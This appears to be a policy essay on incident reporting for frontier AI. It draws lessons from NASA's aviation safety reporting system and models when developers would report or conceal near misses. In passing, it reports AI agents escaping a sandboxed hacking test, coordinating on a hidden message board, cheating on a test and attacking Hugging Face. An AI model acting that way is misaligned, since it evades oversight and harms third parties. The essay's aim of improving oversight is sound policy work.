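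A law could let any customer, tester or website owner report incidents voluntarily on a short common form, while requiring operators to report only a few recognisable events, such as an agent trying to break into someone else's system. Under such a law, Trajectory would have had to report its October incident, regardless of who made the model. An agency could sort the voluntary reports by model and version and look first for sudden clusters.

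Sorting these reports would require better forms. Most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues studied ask for the model's name but have no standard question about its version or how the person was using it. The British hospital, bank and recruiter whose summaries lost the word "not" could all name the same model and still leave officials unsure whether they had all found the same fault. Even if officials identified a fault in an open-weight model, its developer could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone install it.

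## Aviation's confidential reporting system and how its incentives would transfer

People who want frontier developers to report near misses most often point to American aviation, where pilots and other workers now send in about 10,000 reports a month. Governor Newsom's expert group cited aviation's limited immunity in 2025 as a way to encourage reporting. (In their report, Bommasani and colleagues credit the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates accidents. NASA actually runs the main system.)

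The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The NTSB found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

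### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more if a different agency handled the reports and kept their names secret. It chose NASA, which employs aviation researchers but can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, and the FAA still provides most of its funding.

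Anyone can report a safety problem to NASA, whether or not it led to an incident. Of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,418 from general aviation pilots and 1,302 from flight attendants. The rest came from air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and others.

Each report has a strip at the top with the sender's name and contact details, which an analyst may use to phone the sender with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. Its staff remove anything else that could identify the people involved and eventually destroy the original. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and NASA has promised not to hand them over. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached this confidentiality. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA also bars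 its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The returned strip is the sender's proof of having reported, and it can be valuable. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
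- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The promise of confidentiality also doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA asks people not to send such reports, and forwards any it receives to the authorities with names attached.

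Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They group reports about the same event and, if they find an urgent hazard, send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross that warned crews off a closed area. NASA can't order such changes. It also publishes a searchable database and a monthly newsletter that retells selected reports.

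### Whether voluntary reporting makes flying safer

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The reports also helped shape the 1981 rule banning non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, and the collision avoidance systems airliners now carry.

These are real benefits, but NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) claims that voluntary reporting has "significantly contributed" to the safety of American airlines. This is plausible, but aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same period, and the FAA is not a neutral judge of its own programmes. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of safety either. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights.

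Voluntary reports also give an uneven picture of what goes wrong. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 reports by European airline pilots and found that pilots reported some types of mistakes more often than others. Confidential reporting had positive effects, but opportunities to learn were especially scarce when the cause was a pilot's poor decision.

Britain started a similar aviation scheme in 1982 and Canada followed in 1985, but the idea has worked less well in other industries. NASA runs a version for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. Some companies left because they thought it was ineffective. This fits the argument in *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) that people report voluntarily only if they believe someone will respond.

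### What near misses and other industries suggest

The crash of Flight 514 shows why reports of near misses are worth collecting. Near misses are also far more common than accidents. In the hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. If the ratio were 300 to 1, a law that required reports only after harm would leave out 300 near misses for every harm event it covered. Nobody knows the ratio for frontier AI, but the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May 2026 resembles the first airliner's escape from the mountain. Only some people inside one company knew about the board, and agents used a similar one to attack Hugging Face two months later.

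Wei and Heim compare reporting systems by seven features:

- the goal, which is either to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable;
- who sends and who receives the reports;
- whether the incidents concern safety, security or people's rights;
- how close an event must come to causing harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- who knows the sender's identity;
- what happens after a report.

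They apply this scheme to nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their most useful finding for AI is that few systems succeed at both learning and accountability. A company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that might fine it. Regulators therefore tend to run the compulsory systems, which usually cover severe harm. Bodies without the power to punish are better placed to run voluntary ones. Many industries have several systems, and the FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

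Some good evidence supports compulsory reporting. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from device manufacturers that are required to send them. Laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. But companies can easily evade a vague duty to report. When American regulators asked carmakers for documents about safety defects, some denied that the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

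Wei and Heim also warn against too many separate reporting duties. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes it hard to combine the results. Several channels can work well if someone brings the reports together. The FAA learns of an estimated 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife, mostly through one system but also through at least ten others.

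This suggests two channels for frontier AI, a legal duty to tell a regulator about serious incidents and a confidential route to another body for near misses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also favours a mixed system. The division need not be strict, though. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to the EU's aviation rules, which make some reports compulsory but still require authorities to remove names and avoid punishing the people who report. The paper suggests a similar approach for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act.

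### A simple model of the developer's choice

Suppose a developer finds a near miss that nobody outside the company knows about. If the company reports it, it would lose R through legal fees, bad publicity and delays. If it stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability q, and the company would then lose R plus a penalty P for having hidden it. P includes any fine and the extra lawsuits and loss of trust that come from concealment.

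The expected cost of silence is q(R + P). Reporting is the cheaper choice when R is less than that, which rearranges to:

P > R(1 − q)/q

The table works this out with invented numbers, in millions of dollars.

| Cost of reporting (R) | Chance of discovery (q) | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 450 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Cutting the cost of reporting tenfold reduces the necessary penalty tenfold, and raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% reduces it ninefold. A government that did both would need a penalty of just over $5 million instead of more than $450 million.

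California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is too low in all four rows. If that fine were the only cost of concealment, a developer facing a reporting cost of $50 million would save money by staying silent unless the chance of discovery was above 98%. With a reporting cost of $5 million, that threshold is still 83%. The fine also applies only to reportable incidents, so the legal penalty for hiding OpenAI's message board was almost certainly zero. The EU's maximum of €600 million for a company with annual revenue of €20 billion would be enough even for the first row, but only if the incident was reportable and the Commission imposed a fine close to the maximum.

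Developers report some incidents that no law clearly covers, so they must have reasons other than legal duty. Part of P doesn't depend on reporting laws. For example, a company that hides an attack on a government website risks losing the government as a customer. Reporting can also reduce R by bringing benefits such as goodwill or help from officials.

The model leaves out several other things:

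- A developer can report only what it has noticed, and a high cost of reporting may discourage it from looking.
- Nobody knows q. Executives who are confident that a secret will keep may set it too low.
- A cautious company might report even when silence is cheaper on average, to avoid a small risk of an enormous penalty.
- The people deciding may not bear the costs. An engineer may want to report an incident while the company's lawyers don't.
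- R counts only the costs to the developer. Other companies may gain a lot from a warning that the developer finds expensive to give.

The model is therefore better for comparing proposals than for calculating a fine. It is related to, but much simpler than, the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), which adds self-reporting to an economic model of law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell find two advantages to self-reporting: the government saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. People who report still pay something in their scheme, and a safe harbour could likewise work without waiving every penalty. With R at 5, q at 0.5 and P at 25, silence costs an average of $15 million, so the government could fine a company up to $10 million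 after it reported without making silence cheaper.

### How the proposals would change the calculation

Most proposed reforms change one of the three quantities. Safe harbours and confidentiality lower R. Informants, audits and record-keeping raise q, and fines raise P. In September 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face, GovAI made seven recommendations that together affect all three.

| GovAI's recommendation | Likely effect on the developer's choice |
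|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Raises P, because hiding one would become illegal |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Raises P for incidents such as the breach |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | May raise R, because a report could bring in investigators |
| Require more reliable ways to trace agents | Raises q |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Raises q, because the evidence survives |
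| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Lowers R |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | May raise R a little, but makes each report more useful to others |

The seven measures work better together. On its own, the requirement for independent investigations could discourage the reports that would trigger them, which is one reason to pair it with a safe harbour. A duty to report near misses would do little if developers could delete the records. Wei and Heim note that some firms already keep fewer records for fear that opponents will use them in court.

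*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) lists four concerns that discourage developers from reporting: exposing commercial secrets, damaging the company's reputation, increasing its legal liability, and taking these risks while competitors do not report. Three of the paper's ten co-authors did the work at Google DeepMind.

A safe harbour deals mainly with liability. The paper suggests copying those in environmental and financial regulation. For a frontier developer, the most valuable protection might be a rule that keeps the report out of court, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a company's disclosures can become evidence against it. A survey that Wei and Heim cite offers some support for this, as 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from legal discovery, the process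 by which the other side in a lawsuit obtains documents.

A law cannot waive bad publicity, so Kolt and colleagues would also limit what each recipient sees. Governments would receive the full report with the developer's name. Other developers would learn what had gone wrong, but not the details of how the company had trained its model, or the company's name if naming it was likely to be damaging. Only developers that contributed reports would receive any, which gives each company a reason to take part and makes it harder to benefit from others' reports without contributing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use the arrangement unclear.

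Their most unusual idea is a refundable bond. Developers would commit in advance to a voluntary reporting scheme and pay in money that they would get back in instalments while they took part in good faith. A developer caught hiding an incident would presumably lose the money not yet returned. The bond therefore raises P without a new fine, and paying in together gives developers some assurance that their competitors will report too.

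The paper doesn't suggest an amount, but in the case shown in the first row of the table, a bond of $500 million would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. Once the developer had got half of it back, only $250 million would be at stake, and it would again lose less money by staying silent. The scheme would have to hold a large sum until the end or require new payments. Someone would also have to decide what counts as good faith. Developers with the most to hide could refuse to join, so a bond seems more promising as a legal requirement than as a voluntary promise, though an amount large enough to influence Google could bankrupt a start-up.

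*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends that India require telecoms companies to report high-risk AI incidents and legally protect those that report in good faith. It would also keep their identities secret and give them access to anonymised lessons from the rest of the industry. Like European aviation, this would combine a legal duty to report with protection for those who do. The proposal is not government policy, and it covers AI in telecoms networks rather than the developers of foundation models.

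### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

The FAA's offer of protection from penalties is valuable to pilots because the agency can take away their licences. Frontier developers don't need a licence, and in most places the law doesn't forbid the conduct behind a typical near miss. A regulator's promise not to punish OpenAI for the message board would have given the company nothing, because there was no penalty to waive. Safe harbours may therefore work better alongside stricter rules, because companies would then have more to gain from the protection.

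Aviation's reporting system also protects individuals from the government, by waiving official penalties. An engineer at an AI company has much less to fear from the government than from an employer, so a similar waiver would not address the engineer's main risk. The FAA's other voluntary schemes depend partly on labour unions, which Wei and Heim describe as virtually non-existent in the AI industry. Whistleblower laws would have to provide some of the protection that unions provide in aviation.

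Confidentiality is difficult in frontier AI because there are so few developers. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands by removing a name, a date and a flight number. If an official bulletin said that hundreds of agents running on an unreleased model had escaped from a hacking test, most people in the industry could guess which company was involved. Kolt and colleagues accept that anonymity may fail in such cases. Publishing lessons in batches months later would help hide the source but would also delay the warning.

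AI developers also have more secrets to protect than airlines do. Two airlines that fly the same aircraft can exchange warnings about its landing gear without giving away a competitive advantage. An honest account of why agents cooperated to cheat on a test might reveal how the developer trained them. OpenAI withheld some of those details from the published version of the METR investigation. Wei and Heim doubt that competing developers would share enough for others to learn from.

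AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate anyone. The board lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, and companies tend to cooperate because they gain access to information about the incident. US law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Chatzipanagiotis that recommends independent investigators for AI and separating reporting from liability. The paper warns that unless companies, regulators and investigators are separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The White House's arrangements look risky by this standard, because the head of the FTC also co-chairs the task force that demands reports.

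An investigator for frontier AI would need the power to question staff and to demand transcripts, logs and access to the model. Wijk and colleagues had some of this access at OpenAI, but only because the company agreed to it. The investigator should not be able to impose fines. The UK's AISI and America's NIST have useful expertise, but both work closely with developers and might find it awkward to publish harsh findings about them. A separate body would be more credible, though it would have to compete with the developers for staff.

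Finally, the FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations, while many AI incidents involve both accident and choice. OpenAI didn't mean its agents to escape, but its staff chose to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Pilots' reports were least informative about poor decisions of this sort. A developer that reports "our agent found a flaw in the sandbox" may leave out the meeting where someone decided the sandbox was good enough. A useful report form would require developers to state who knew about the risk, what they decided and why.

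The FAA's 10-day time limit might transfer better. It runs from when someone knew or should have known about a violation, which discourages people from ignoring warning signs. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI from the alert of 27 June, the company would have needed to report by 7 July to keep its protection, four days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. Anthropic took about two weeks to tell the State Department about the visa applications, so it might have narrowly missed a 10-day deadline.

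### Whether a safe harbour would shield negligence

A careless company could treat a safe harbour as permission to run a dangerous test, report whatever went wrong and avoid the consequences. One of aviation's schemes shows that this worry is reasonable.

The Aviation Safety Action Program lets airline employees report mistakes to a committee made up of their airline, the FAA and usually their union. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for the programme to accept the accident, and the committee agreed. The FAA's committee member had once flown for the same airline. An inspector thought the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety and complained, and the pilots eventually received letters of warning.

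The audit that followed, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2009), found that some committees viewed the scheme as an "amnesty program". The rules didn't clearly define "intentional disregard for safety", so committees had to rely on their own judgement. The auditors also thought it pointless to accept accidents into the programme, because the FAA and the NTSB investigate those anyway. They recommended clearer exclusions, like those in NASA's system, but did not want the FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines.

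Strictness can also drive participants away. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways left the programme in disputes over what happened to colleagues who had reported. Their union said many pilots regarded even extra training as a punishment. A safe harbour for AI would face the same pressures to be stricter and more lenient, so its terms should be clear before the first difficult case.

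Aviation's experience suggests reasonable terms for this protection. It should cover near misses, and perhaps minor incidents, if the developer reports them quickly and completely. It should not cover crimes, deliberate violations or false reports. Victims such as Hugging Face should keep their right to compensation. The developer should have to fix the problem, and should lose its protection if it reports the same failure again without having seriously tried to fix it. Regulators should still be able to act on evidence they obtain elsewhere, as the FAA can. Under these terms, OpenAI could have reported the message board safely in May but would have had no immunity for the attack in July.

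Some negligence would still go unpunished, since a developer might report a near miss caused by carelessness without penalty. That seems acceptable if the regulator would otherwise never have heard of the near miss, because a company that successfully hides one also goes unpunished.

### Whether reports would swamp the recipient

NASA received 408 reports per working day in 2023. It handles this volume by giving most of them only brief attention. Every report is read and assigned a broad category, but analysts choose which ones to study in detail and add to the public database. NASA combines multiple reports about the same event into a single record. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can often tell quickly whether a report describes a new hazard or a familiar one.

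AI incident reporting is far below that volume. Schwab and colleagues cite a count of 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before. OpenAI reported to California more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents. Even if several developers had as many, a small office could read every report.

There would be many more reports if developers had to report every time a model tried to cheat on a test, or if anyone running an agent could file reports automatically. The 2,000 reports a day in the earlier illustration would be about 730,000 a year, roughly seven times NASA's intake in 2023. AI could help with the first reading, as Claude did when Anthropic searched its own transcripts, but people would still have to check the reports that looked most serious.

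Failing to use reports may be a greater danger than receiving too many. The 2009 auditors found that the FAA wasn't combining the airline programme's reports nationally or looking for trends, and that the same problems, such as aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, appeared quarter after quarter with the same proposed remedies. An AI agency could avoid this by asking for the model and version on every report, and by publishing how many hazards it had passed on to companies and what they had done about them.
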